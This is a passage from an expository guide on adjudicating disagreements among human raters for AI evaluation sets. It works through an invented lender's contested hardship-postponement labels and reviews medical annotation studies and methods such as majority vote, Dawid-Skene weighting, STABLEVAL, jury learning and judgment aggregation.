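*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) used an arbiter to build a test set of 500 questions about patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Two oncologists answered each question independently. If they differed, a senior haematologist opened the same patient record, with the same cut-off date, and saw both answers side by side with the evidence and comments behind them. The haematologist could adopt either answer or write a third. If only one oncologist had answered, the haematologist had to verify that answer.

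The oncologists agreed on 326 questions. The haematologist settled another 143 and sorted those disagreements into five categories. The researchers dropped the remaining 31 because either both oncologists or the haematologist had abstained.

| Category | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable or equivalent | The answers mean the same or differ only in wording | 39.2% |
| Clinically insignificant | One oncologist made an error that would not change a clinical decision | 36.4% |
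| Clinically significant | The answers would lead to different treatment | 8.4% |
| Ambiguous question or evidence | The record is insufficient or unclear, or the question has more than one defensible reading | 7.0% |
| Different granularity | Both answers are right but give different levels of detail | 3.5% |

In the other 5.6%, one oncologist had abstained.

Much of this disagreement was about how to write an answer down, which can't happen on the lender's form because it offers only "grant" and "refuse". The lender also can't call any of its disputes insignificant, since each one affects whether a borrower gets a postponement. It would need to split the "ambiguous" category into cases where the file has too little information and cases where the rule is vague. This taxonomy mixes the cause of a dispute with its consequences, and the lender should record them separately.

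An arbiter asked for one answer will usually give one, even when another is defensible. The haematologist called only about ten of the disagreements ambiguous, but later reviewed 115 answers in which an AI system had departed from the reference labels and judged both answers defensible in 39 of them. In another 11, the haematologist judged that the system was right and the reference label was wrong. Moll and colleagues acknowledge that their only arbiter had drafted the questions and that nobody reviewed the rulings.

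Hiding where each answer came from makes it harder for an arbiter to favour a trusted colleague. In *Peerify* (2026), a test of how well models verify claims in peer reviews, two language models labelled each claim. When they disagreed, a human arbiter saw both labels in random order, without the models' names. The arbiter rejected both labels and supplied a third in about one in ten disagreements. The lender uses only two labels, so its arbiter must be allowed to declare a request open.

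### Discussion to consensus

Under the scoring manual for *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, two raters discuss a case only if their scores differ by at least two points on a scale. Each rater first rereads the case description alone, and then they exchange scores and written justifications. They agree on a final score, which may be one that neither gave, and write down why. They track smaller differences without discussing them, in case one rater always scores a point higher.

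Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, measured how much discussion adds to a majority vote. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,958 photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can lead to vision loss. They then discussed every image they had disagreed on until all three gave the same grade. Of the images finally graded as moderate disease or worse, each specialist working alone had identified between 74.4% and 82.1%. A majority vote of the three identified 88.1%, and the remaining 11.9% were identified only through discussion.

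These percentages compare the specialists with their own final consensus, which scores 100% by definition. The vote would still have appeared to miss cases if the specialists had talked each other into seeing disease that was not there. But most of the additional cases were probably real. When one retina specialist reviewed the errors that three other eye doctors had made by majority vote, the most common cause (36%) was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that a colleague can point to on the image.

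The new labels also changed the measured benefit of higher image resolution. It seemed to improve the algorithm's detection of mild or worse disease by less than 1% when measured against the majority vote, but raised its score from 0.952 to 0.984, where 1 is perfect, when measured against the consensus. The researchers had tuned the algorithm on images adjudicated in the same way, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a team with only the majority labels might have decided that higher resolution was hardly worth using.

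Discussion also showed that the official boundaries between grades were unclear in places, and many disputes ended once the specialists agreed on sharper definitions. It also revealed that some specialists had been applying the rule for swelling at the centre of the retina with twice the radius the protocol allowed. The panel then reassessed every image that might show the condition, including those nobody had disagreed about. If the lender changes how it reads "documented", it will likewise have to recheck every request that depends on the word.

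A panel that settles disagreements through discussion alone may treat like cases differently. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), a radiologist and two trainees graded 50 knee X-rays for arthritis and discussed the ones they disagreed on. No fixed rule governed the discussion, so two X-rays with the same three initial grades could receive different final grades. For a lender, that would mean giving different answers to borrowers with equivalent files.

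### Anonymous written rounds

Anonymous rounds replace the meeting with written comments. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 1,100 chest X-rays with two separate panels. Three radiologists from each panel first read each image alone. In each later round, the three took turns in random order, saw the earlier labels and comments without names, labelled the image again and added comments. They stopped when they agreed or after two rounds, and a majority vote settled any remaining disagreements. One panel continued for up to three more rounds to test whether the extra rounds helped.

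Two rounds resolved 88% of the disagreements within the panels. Because both panels had the same images, the researchers could also check whether a different panel would have reached the same result. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha between the two panels under three ways of combining the readers' opinions.

| Finding | Majority vote | Positive if any reader says so | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
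| Fracture | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Airspace opacity | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Nodule | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Agreement between the panels rose clearly for only two of the six findings. The problem with fractures was that readers overlooked them, and once one reader pointed out a break, the others quickly accepted it. Disputes about where to draw a line, such as how much fluid is too much, lasted longer. After discussion, the second panel still reported more positives than the first for every finding except fractures. In one case, the two panels reached opposite conclusions about whether a lung had collapsed. Agreement on nodules fell, partly because the second panel often chose "hedge", which the researchers counted as "present".

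So a panel can agree on an answer that an equally qualified panel would not share. Its members may still have good reasons for changing their minds. In one image, most of the first panel saw no enlarged heart until the lone dissenter measured the heart against the width of the chest.

*Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) examines why some disagreements remain after adjudication. Thirty-six experts worked in panels of three. Each panel divided one patient's night into 30-second windows and assigned each window one of five sleep stages. The experts disagreed on 4,543 of the 10,349 windows. Each expert then reviewed the panel's contested windows in turn, under a pseudonym. To submit a label, the expert had to cite at least one of the written scoring rules and say how far the window met its criteria.

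After three rounds, 1,667 windows (37%) remained unresolved. More rounds would probably have settled some of them, because each expert had only one turn and the first could not respond to what the other two wrote.

The best predictor of an unresolved dispute was whether the experts had cited different features of the recording. If only some panel members mentioned slow-wave activity, a pattern typical of deep sleep, the odds that the dispute would remain unresolved were about 167 times higher, calculated from the published coefficient. A difference in work experience multiplied the odds by only 1.8. But the citations partly restate the disagreement, because an expert who still thinks a window shows deep sleep will cite the rule about slow waves, and a colleague who still disagrees will cite another rule. They still help a coordinator by identifying the exact criterion on which the experts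 differ.

### Referral to the owner of the rule

If a dispute is about what a rule means, the lender can take it to the rule's owner, the person with authority over it. The coordinator writes one question, such as "Does a photograph of an injury count as documentation?", and lists the possible readings and every request each would affect. The owner does not need to know which rater preferred which reading. The owner picks a reading and gives a reason, or declines to decide for now, and the coordinator applies the answer to all the listed requests.

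None of the medical experiments tested this procedure. Its advantage is that the result has authority. If the three raters agreed among themselves that photographs count, they would be setting lending policy without permission, and another panel might decide the opposite.

The owner can also answer such questions before the main labelling begins. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), annotators try the guidelines on about 50 samples, and the organisers fix whatever proves ambiguous before five people label each item. The paper treats the remaining disagreements as real, partly because all five labels differed on only about 1% of items. That is weak evidence, because an unclear rule with two readings would split five people into two groups, not five. A pilot would have removed some of the lender's 18 disputes over unclear rules, but it could not have covered every kind of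 document that borrowers send.

### From medical images to conflicts of aims

Most labels in the medical studies concern a matter of fact, such as whether a bone is broken, although none of the three experiments had an independent test that could show who was right. The lender's slips are similar. A rater who has found the second page of a doctor's letter can show it to the others, which will usually end the dispute. The medical results are therefore good evidence that the lender should have people reread such files and point to what they see, instead of voting.

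They are weaker evidence about unclear rules. The retina specialists settled disputes by making their definitions more precise, but the chest X-ray study suggests that two panels can settle on different thresholds. This is a smaller problem for a hospital than for a lender, because a patient's later tests may show which reading was right, while no later test can show what "documented" meant in a lender's rule.

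Conflicts of aims are the least like image reading. In the dispute over the borrower who would "probably" be back at work within three months, neither the policy specialist nor the compliance specialist has overlooked anything. If they agree after an hour, one may have changed their priorities, grown tired, or given way on this request in return for the next one. The agreed label would not show which of these happened. One of the sleep experts urged the researchers to recognise "truly subjective cases" instead of forcing a consensus, advice that fits the lender's disputes about aims better than it fits sleep.

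*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, a company that builds automated judges of AI output, resolves disagreements among experts. A senior expert rules on ordinary disagreements, and the company revises any definition that keeps causing them. When reasonable experts differ at a deeper level, which the paper calls "reasonable pluralism", the company asks a larger group of experts to decide under the same guidelines. If they can't agree, the majority wins.

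A larger group can show how widely people share a view. If nine out of ten colleagues reject an answer, the rater who gave it may have misunderstood something. But if they split six to four, one person changing their mind would tie the vote, and the lender would have learned mainly that its staff are divided. It should pass that result to the owner of the rule and keep the case open until the owner decides. Goldfarb and colleagues concede that single labels remove ambiguity that may be meaningful, and they plan to mark it in future. They also leave open whether another equally qualified panel would have set different standards.

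Leaving cases open can change a study's conclusions. Baltay and colleagues used the knee X-rays to test whether an AI assistant helped high-school students spot arthritis. Scored against a public database's labels, the assistant raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. The panel judged 23 of the 50 images indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that was no longer statistically significant. Significance is harder to reach with fewer images, but the estimated benefit was also smaller. The gain was also not significant when the researchers counted all the indeterminate images as healthy, or all as arthritic.

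An evaluation set can keep open cases while dropping faulty ones. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutors, two stages of labelling conflicted on 57 items. A senior researcher removed 21 whose questions did not test the intended risk, and kept but flagged the other 36, which fitted more than one category.

### How adjudication goes wrong

Raters may defer to a senior colleague before anyone has weighed the reasons. When Schaekermann and colleagues first held their discussions in person, the panel drifted towards the views of its most dominant members and those who seemed most expert. The same thing happened by video, so they moved to written comments under pseudonyms. At the lender, the policy specialist may report to the head of lending policy, who will rule on the wording. The coordinator should therefore strip names and roles from the labels, although members of a small team may still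 recognise each other's arguments. Raters may be deferring if they give up their first labels without citing anything new, or if one person's first label nearly always becomes the ruling. That person may simply be right, so the coordinator should reread some of the files before drawing a conclusion.

A panel member in a cautious role can acquire a veto in practice, because colleagues find it awkward to overrule a warning. Each of the lender's 60 contested requests has at least one vote to refuse, so a veto would turn them all into refusals. The reference labels would then contain 110 refusals out of 200, compared with 72 under a majority vote. The chest X-ray study tested the same idea by counting a finding as present if any reader reported it. The two panels then agreed more on fractures, but their agreement on airspace opacity fell from 0.62 to 0.43. The rule works well when one alert reader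 spots a fracture that others missed, but when readers differ in judgment, the result mostly depends on how cautious the most cautious reader is. The lender should suspect a veto if nearly all its rulings on contested requests go the same way.

Adjudicators may also follow a model's reasoning. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined two collections of news summaries that earlier annotators had checked for unsupported statements. Where the old label and two language models did not all agree, two of the paper's authors decided the case. They could see the old label and each model's explanation and marked passage. When both models contradicted the old label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases in one collection and 55 of 63 in the other. The measured accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 87.7% to 96.2% on the first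 collection.

Nobody decided the same cases without the explanations, so the study can't show whether the models found real mistakes or only persuaded the adjudicators. If the two adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, a five-way vote settled the label, and two of the five votes came from the models being tested. The adjudicators also never reviewed cases where both models agreed with the old label, so they could find errors that had counted against the models but not errors that both models shared with the old label.

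*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) gives firmer evidence of persuasion. In this preregistered experiment, 410 people labelled excerpts from community conversations, some with a language model's suggestions and some without. The suggestions did not save time, but they made people more confident in their work and moved their labels strongly towards the model's. Grading the model against those labels raised its score significantly. These were first-time raters, and experts settling a dispute may be harder to sway, but the lender has no reason to take the risk. It should finish its rulings before anyone runs the system on the set.

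An arbiter can also have less information than the raters. In Kızıltoprak, Karaca and Uslu (2026), *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, two gum specialists classified 105 patients from full charts and X-rays and disagreed on 12. They resolved five through discussion. A third specialist decided the other seven but, for data-protection reasons, saw only short case summaries. The three language models being tested saw the same summaries, and all of them matched the arbiter on all seven cases. Removing those cases lowered the models' kappas for disease stage only slightly, for example from 0.73 to 0.69 for Claude, so the conclusions held. This check was worthwhile, and it was possible only because the researchers had recorded which cases the arbiter decided and what information the arbiter had.

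Finally, raters can agree on a wrong label. Ibrahim, Bessghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Keyword*, had two people sort 1,000 Arabic posts containing a word for anxiety into six categories, then reviewed all the posts, including the 511 on which both had agreed. The review changed 120 of the agreed labels, or 23.5%. Of these, 96 came from a single catch-all category whose instructions overlapped with another category's. Both annotators had apparently read the unclear instruction in the same way. In the other five categories, only about 7% of agreed labels changed.

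The revised labels are open to doubt. One author proposed each label and another checked it, so the checker may have been swayed by the proposed label. A new annotator, working from the guidelines alone, matched 75.5% of the labels that the reviewers had confirmed but only 43.6% of those they had adjudicated. Ibrahim and colleagues also did not code their reasons for each decision on the disputed posts, so they could not analyse the causes afterwards.

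### Whether compliance should have the last word

The compliance specialist could object to giving the raters equal weight. If the lender breaks the law, only the compliance specialist has to answer to the regulator, so it seems unfair to let the engineer and the policy specialist outvote them. If the compliance specialist's label always prevailed, the reference labels would contain 92 refusals.

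The objection is right about questions of law. A lender can't grant or refuse a request in breach of a legal duty just because two out of three employees would like to. The head of compliance should decide what the duty requires. If the law itself is unclear, the head of compliance may choose the cautious reading, provided the ruling records that choice and the lender can revisit it when a court or regulator settles the point.

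But "we could not defend this later" is often a prediction about risk, not a statement of law. Every postponement carries some risk for the lender. So does every refusal, since a borrower who would have recovered may default, and refusing can also create legal risk. The head of lending policy has to weigh these risks and should treat the compliance specialist's warning as evidence. A practical test is to ask the head of compliance to name the legal rule and explain what it requires for this file. If the head of compliance can do that, the answer binds everyone. Otherwise, compliance's view is one of three to consider.

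### A protocol for the lender

*StemBind* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, gives each type of disagreement its own resolution rule and a fallback if that rule fails. The lender can do the same.

1. **Close the first round.** The coordinator stores the first labels unchanged, removes names and roles from a working copy, and keeps the AI system's outputs away from everyone until the rulings are complete.
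2. **Look for slips.** Each rater rereads the contested files, mixed with some unanimous ones. A rater may correct a label only by pointing to what they overlooked or misread. If all three labels then match, the case is settled.
3. **Look for missing facts.** The coordinator searches for records that the lender held on the day of the request and adds them to the case, so that the system will see them too. The raters then label the request again. If the fact can't be found and the answer depends on it, the case stays open for lack of facts.
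4. **Refer unclear wording.** The rule's owner answers a written question that covers every affected request. If the owner declines, go to step 7.
5. **Hold two anonymous rounds on the rest.** Each rater states an answer, quotes the policy wording behind it and responds to the others. The rounds stop early if all three agree and each can say what changed their mind.
6. **Refer what remains.** The head of compliance decides any question of law. The head of lending policy may set a priority between aims, with a reason, or leave the matter open.
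7. **Test the answers.** A senior lending officer who was not a rater reads the full file and the written case for each answer. If only one answer follows from the policy and the facts, the case is settled. If both do, it is open with two defensible answers.
8. **Check the unanimous cases.** The coordinator rechecks all requests that depend on a newly interpreted word, and a fresh reader labels a random sample of the others.
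9. **Record the result.** Each ruling states the cause, who decided, what they saw, the reason and any remaining objection.

The senior officer joins the procedure late so that they judge only whether an argument holds up and have no power to choose a policy. The officer could still be too strict or too lenient, so a second person should independently test some of the same answers.

### The lender's rulings

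The decorator's request goes through step 4. The head of lending policy rules that a photograph of an injury counts as documentation if the file also contains something from another person that supports the loss of work. The client's email does, so the reference label is "grant". The ruling must also apply to borrowers the lender would rather refuse. A later section covers reusing the ruling.

The table gives the invented results for all 60 contested requests.

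| Cause | Contested | Settled | Open, too few facts | Open, two defensible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing facts | 15 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Unclear rule | 18 | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| Different aims | 15 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 42 | 4 | 14 |

In the 11 settled cases with missing facts, the lender had received the necessary document by the day of the request, but the copy made for the evaluation set omitted it. In the other four, no such document existed. The lender could have asked those borrowers for more information at the time, but "grant" and "refuse" were the only labels available.

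The head of lending policy settled 14 of the unclear-rule cases. The other four depend on whether a borrower's own signed statement is enough, and the head wants to decide that when the lender next revises the policy. The senior officer found that both readings followed from the current wording.

Three of the disputes about aims ended when the head of compliance showed that the duty to treat salaried and self-employed borrowers alike decided the answer. Two more ended when a rater could not write out how "refuse" followed from the policy. The remaining ten involve predictions, such as the doctor's statement that the borrower will "probably" recover. The head of lending policy could set how likely recovery has to be, but nobody at the lender has counted how often such borrowers recover, so the head keeps both answers.

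The coordinator then looks for photographs and the other points the rulings cover in the 140 unanimous requests, and a fresh reader labels a random sample of 40 of them. No label changes, so the set has 140 + 42 = 182 settled cases and 18 open ones. The other 100 labels could still include errors. If eight of the 140 were wrong, a random sample of 40 would miss all eight about 6% of the time.

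## Combining labels by formula, and when this misleads

Ruling on the lender's 60 contested requests took the time of two department heads, a senior lending officer and three raters. A team that lacks the time, or has nobody with authority over the policy, can instead use a formula to combine its raters' labels. This labels every case within seconds but doesn't use the raters' reasons.

### Majority vote

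In the invented example, a majority vote would label 38 of the 60 contested requests as grants and 22 as refusals. The 60 include the 18 requests that adjudication left open, and the final labels would not show that raters had disagreed about any of them.

The usual argument for voting comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If raters are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently, a majority is right more often than a single rater, and larger panels do better. If three raters are each right 80% of the time, the chance that at least two of them are right is

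0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 90%

With nine such raters, the majority is right 98% of the time.

Most of the gain disappears if raters make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. On one dataset of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which a standard formula converts into a number of independent votes:

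effective votes = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

The panel was right on 72.0% of these items and the best single model on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates as the panel's would have reached about 94%. Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of sentences that also divided the 100 people, but variation in human disagreement across items explained only 6.8% of the shortfall.

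Raters from three departments probably share fewer mistakes than nine language models do. But the lender's raters all worked from the same copies of the files, so a missing page could mislead all three.

### Weighting raters by their estimated accuracy

A majority vote counts every rater equally, even if one is much more careful than the others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing the correct answers. They developed the method for patient records, where the patient's true response may be unavailable.

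Their model assumes that every case has one true label, which nobody observes. Each rater has an error table, which gives the probability of each answer for each true label. The raters' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. The calculation alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the tables:

1. Take provisional true labels, usually from a majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's answers with the provisional labels to estimate the error tables and the share of cases with each true label.
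3. Use these estimates to calculate the probability of each true label for every case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the probabilities as the new provisional labels, until the figures stop changing.

Suppose that the lender's calculation has reached the invented estimates below, and that "grant" is the true label for 60% of requests.

| Rater | Says "grant" when grant is true | Says "grant" when refuse is true |
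|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Policy specialist | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| Compliance specialist | 0.80 | 0.05 |

On 24 requests, only the compliance specialist refused. For each possible true label, the lender multiplies that label's overall share by the probability of each rater's answer given that label. The compliance specialist refuses with probability 1 − 0.80 = 0.20 if the true label is grant and 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 if it is refuse.

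grant: 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.93 × 0.20 = 0.1060

refuse: 0.4 × 0.20 × 0.12 × 0.95 = 0.0091

probability of grant = 0.1060 ÷ (0.1060 + 0.0091) = 92%

With these estimates, the more probable label matches the majority vote for every possible combination of answers, so the model adds only a degree of confidence. But if the lender runs the calculation to the end on its 600 labels, the probability for the 24 requests rises to 98%, and the policy specialist's error table becomes nearly perfect, at 0.97 and 0.03. The more probable label then differs from the majority vote on the four requests that only the policy specialist granted, where "grant" gets a probability of 65%.

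The policy specialist gets this rating because they agree with each colleague more often than the colleagues agree with each other. A rater who is nearly always right would produce that pattern, but so would a rater whose views fall between those of two others.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) explains that three informative raters are enough to estimate the model from their answers alone, if its assumptions hold. With only three, however, the lender cannot check those assumptions. The model has seven unknowns: the share of true grants and two error rates for each rater. The eight possible combinations of answers provide seven independent figures, and the fitted model reproduces all the lender's counts exactly, which leaves no data to test the assumptions against.

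### When the lone dissenter is right

Suppose the compliance specialist refused one of the 24 requests because a legal duty required it, and refused another after overlooking a page. The model gives both the same 92% probability of "grant". If the lender uses "grant" as the reference label for both, the first label will be wrong, and the evaluation will penalize a system that follows the law.

The specialist's error table also becomes less accurate, because whenever the specialist is the only rater who knows about a rule, the next round of the calculation counts the refusal as probably a mistake. Adding raters can make the result worse. If two more engineers with the same error rates also granted the request, the calculated probability that granting is correct would rise from 92% to 99.6%, even if neither knew about the legal duty.

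Kohli found a similar problem when using the Dawid-Skene model on safety ratings of chatbot conversations. The model is designed to find a single true answer, so it treated legitimate minority opinions as signs of incompetent raters and moved too much probability to "unsafe".

Raters often disagree for reasons other than carelessness. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts that raters labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, and the words they highlighted to justify each label. On posts that divided raters between hateful and offensive, the overlap between two raters' highlighted words averaged 0.586 when their labels differed and 0.568 when they matched, on a scale where 1 means identical. Raters who disagreed had therefore mostly looked at the same words but drawn the line between hateful and offensive differently. Some may still have missed a joke or a quotation,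 because a rater who misread the post would also highlight an obvious slur.

Repeat labels help separate steady opinions from random errors. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that subtracting the rate at which one rater gives two different answers to the same question from the rate at which two different raters disagree gives exactly the disagreement due to persistent differences between raters. By this measure, persistent differences made up about three quarters of the disagreement in the phrase comparisons that Ponce analysed. The lender can do the same calculation with its hidden repeats, provided it measures both rates on the same requests. But a rater who refuses the same request twice may be wrong both times.

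Chew and colleagues think assuming a single truth is defensible when most of the variation lies between cases and ambiguity consistently predicts errors. Even then, a lender with no time for 60 rulings should read the written reasons for the 24 lone refusals before accepting the model's labels, and set aside any refusals whose reasons cite a legal rule. The model is more useful for deciding which files to review first, such as the four where its label differs from the majority's.

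### STABLEVAL

*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) applies the Dawid-Skene approach to comparing AI systems. Raters grade each system's outputs, for example as incorrect, partly correct or correct. The method estimates error tables as before, then scores each output by averaging the credit for each grade, weighted by that grade's probability, instead of using only the most probable grade. If correct counts 1 and partly correct 0.5, an output with a 70% chance of being correct and a 20% chance of being partly correct earns 0.8. A later section covers scores of this kind.

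The main aim is a stable ranking, in which systems keep their order when the tester removes some raters at random. Under majority vote, removing one rater can flip a label that was decided by a single vote, whereas credit changes gradually.

Bonagiri and colleagues first tested this on simulated raters, where they knew the true grades. The table shows the mean squared error of the systems' scores, multiplied by 1,000.

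| Simulated condition | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 labels per item | 4.78 | 3.59 | 5.71 |
| 5 labels per item | 2.62 | 1.56 | 2.36 |
| 9 labels per item | 1.09 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 40% adversarial raters | 8.42 | 3.47 | 5.54 |

They write that STABLEVAL consistently had a lower error than majority vote, but its error was higher with three labels per item, which is how many the lender has. Ordinary Dawid-Skene had the lowest error throughout. All three methods ranked the systems almost perfectly. Even with 40% adversarial raters, majority vote got 98.8% of the ordering right, compared with 99.8% for STABLEVAL.

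On real labels, STABLEVAL produced steadier rankings than majority vote in one of four datasets. In that dataset, MT-Bench, 65 people had compared answers from six chatbots, and pairs of raters agreed only 53% of the time. When the researchers removed raters, the standard deviation of a chatbot's rank averaged 0.197 under STABLEVAL and 0.259 under majority vote. With all the raters included, both methods ranked the six chatbots in the same order. Two other datasets compared only two systems each, and their order never changed under any method. The fourth dataset had only two raters and 39 outputs, and STABLEVAL's rankings were the least stable of any method's (0.587, against 0.503 for majority vote).

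None of these experiments tested principled disagreement. The simulated raters could be strict, lenient or adversarial, but every item had a true grade and no rater knew a rule that the others did not. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that the method could obscure genuine minority perspectives. Measuring stability would not reveal this problem, because a method can produce stable rankings that are unrelated to quality, such as alphabetical order.

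### Keeping the labels as a distribution

A team can also record the share of raters who chose each answer instead of combining the labels. For the 24 requests that only the compliance specialist refused, the reference would be two-thirds "grant" and one-third "refuse". The two-thirds describes how the raters divided and does not assume that a true answer exists, so it is not a less confident version of the model's 92%, which is the probability that "grant" is the one true answer.

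With three raters, the share who choose a given label can only be 0, one-third, two-thirds or 1, so it is a crude estimate of how a larger group would divide. Kohli found that models trained on three labels per item were only about half as good at identifying disputed items as models trained on all the labels.

A distribution also leaves out who disagreed. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition for models that learn from disagreement, therefore also scores predictions of each person's label. For yes-or-no labels, the error is the share of raters whose answer the model got wrong. If a model predicted three grants for one of the lender's 24 requests, but one of the three raters had refused it, the error would be one-third. The error would be the same if the engineer had refused instead, but the lender could see whose answer the model got wrong.

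### Jury learning

A developer who knows that 40% of people object to a comment must still decide whether to remove it. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue that developers should state openly whose views count and in what proportion. Under their method, a developer specifies what kinds of people should fill the twelve seats of an imaginary jury, for example by gender, race or political affiliation. The mix can vary by topic, so that a jury for posts about women's rights includes more women.

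The researchers trained a model to predict how each of 17,280 people would rate the toxicity of a new social media comment. The training data had 107,620 comments, each rated by five of those people. To judge a comment, the system draws 100 juries that fit the developer's description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict. On a scale from 0 to 4, its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction for everybody.

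Eighteen moderators from Discord and Reddit composed juries for a hypothetical platform, and the researchers could analyse sixteen of these. The juries' share of non-white members was 2.9 times that of the original raters. On average, the juries' verdicts reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, and reversals were more common on comments that the original raters had disagreed about. But the two systems also differed in how well they predicted people's judgments, so the juries' composition may not explain all the reversals. The study did not test whether the new decisions were better.

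For a lender, choosing the seats would be a policy decision. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, says people who label AI outputs can extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, provide evidence about a fact or a community's opinions, or have authority to decide because they represent the people affected. A jury chosen to represent a platform's users has the last role. The lender's employees judge what its policy requires and do not represent borrowers, so they extend the policy owner's judgment. In that role, Coyne argues, disagreement can count as noise and the designers may overrule any label. This works only if the owner already has a view for the raters to match, and the head of lending policy had none about photographs until the decorator's case came up.

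Jury learning also needs many raters in each group. The system does not let a developer fill jury seats from a group with too few people, so a lender with one compliance specialist could not use it.

Later work has improved the predictions. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) presents a model that identifies which group a statement targets and predicts how members of that group would rate it, to flag likely mistakes by the majority. The model in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) matched or beat jury learning on every dataset tested and trained about twice as fast. But *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that such models generally do better on people who tend to agree with others, so the dissenters they are supposed to represent are the hardest to predict. People who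 had supplied more labels were not significantly easier to predict, so collecting more labels from each dissenter may not help.

*NUTMEG* (2025) extends the Dawid-Skene approach to allow different true answers for different groups, while still filtering out careless raters. This would not work for the lender, which has only one person in each role. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes how to infer the rules each group seems to follow and add a minority's distinctive rules to those inferred from majority labels. An added rule can only make an item count as more unsafe, so in practice it works like a veto.

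### When majorities contradict the policy

Voting can fail even if every rater applies the policy correctly to the facts as they see them. To be granted, a request must meet both of the policy's conditions. Suppose the three raters judge the two conditions as follows for one of the 14 requests that only the engineer granted.

| Rater | Documented? | Temporary? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes | Yes | Grant |
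| Policy specialist | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Compliance specialist | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Refuse |

Each rater's label follows from that rater's answers, but the majority label does not follow from the majority answers. If the lender stored all three majority results, its evaluation set would record that the hardship met both conditions and that refusing was correct. A system that accepted those two findings and applied the policy to them would be marked wrong.

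Legal scholars first described this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call its general form the discursive dilemma. A group can vote on each condition and derive the outcome from the results, which here gives "grant", or vote directly on the outcome, which gives "refuse".

The two methods also make different mistakes. Suppose each rater is right about each condition 80% of the time, all errors are independent, and everyone then applies the policy correctly. The table shows how often each method reaches the correct outcome.

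| Facts of the request | Correct outcome | Vote on conditions | Vote on outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented and temporary | Grant | 80% | 70% |
| Only one condition met | Refuse | 91% | 93% |
| Neither condition met | Refuse | 98.9% | 99.5% |

A rater who wrongly rejects either condition will refuse the request, so voting on outcomes turns away more qualified borrowers than voting on conditions does. Voting on conditions wrongly grants slightly more requests, but it gives the lender reasons that are consistent with its decision, which matters if a borrower asks for an explanation.

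But voting on each condition separately can produce an outcome that nobody supports. List and Pettit imagine three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each worker rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Yet every condition has a two-to-one majority, so voting on the conditions would approve it. The lender would also need separate answers about each condition, and Balagopalan and colleagues found that asking such questions can change the result.

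Changing the voting rule does not remove the dilemma. List and Pettit prove that no method can accept every consistent set of individual views, treat all members equally and all questions alike, and always produce complete and logically consistent group judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes later results showing that, under similar conditions, the only consistent method is to let one person decide every question.

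A group therefore has to give something up. Voting on the conditions treats them differently from the outcome, and letting a rule's owner decide gives one person more say than the others. If the lender's raters differed only in strictness, a stricter rater would never accept a condition that a more lenient one rejected, and the problem would not arise. But in the table, the policy and compliance specialists each accept a condition that the other rejects.

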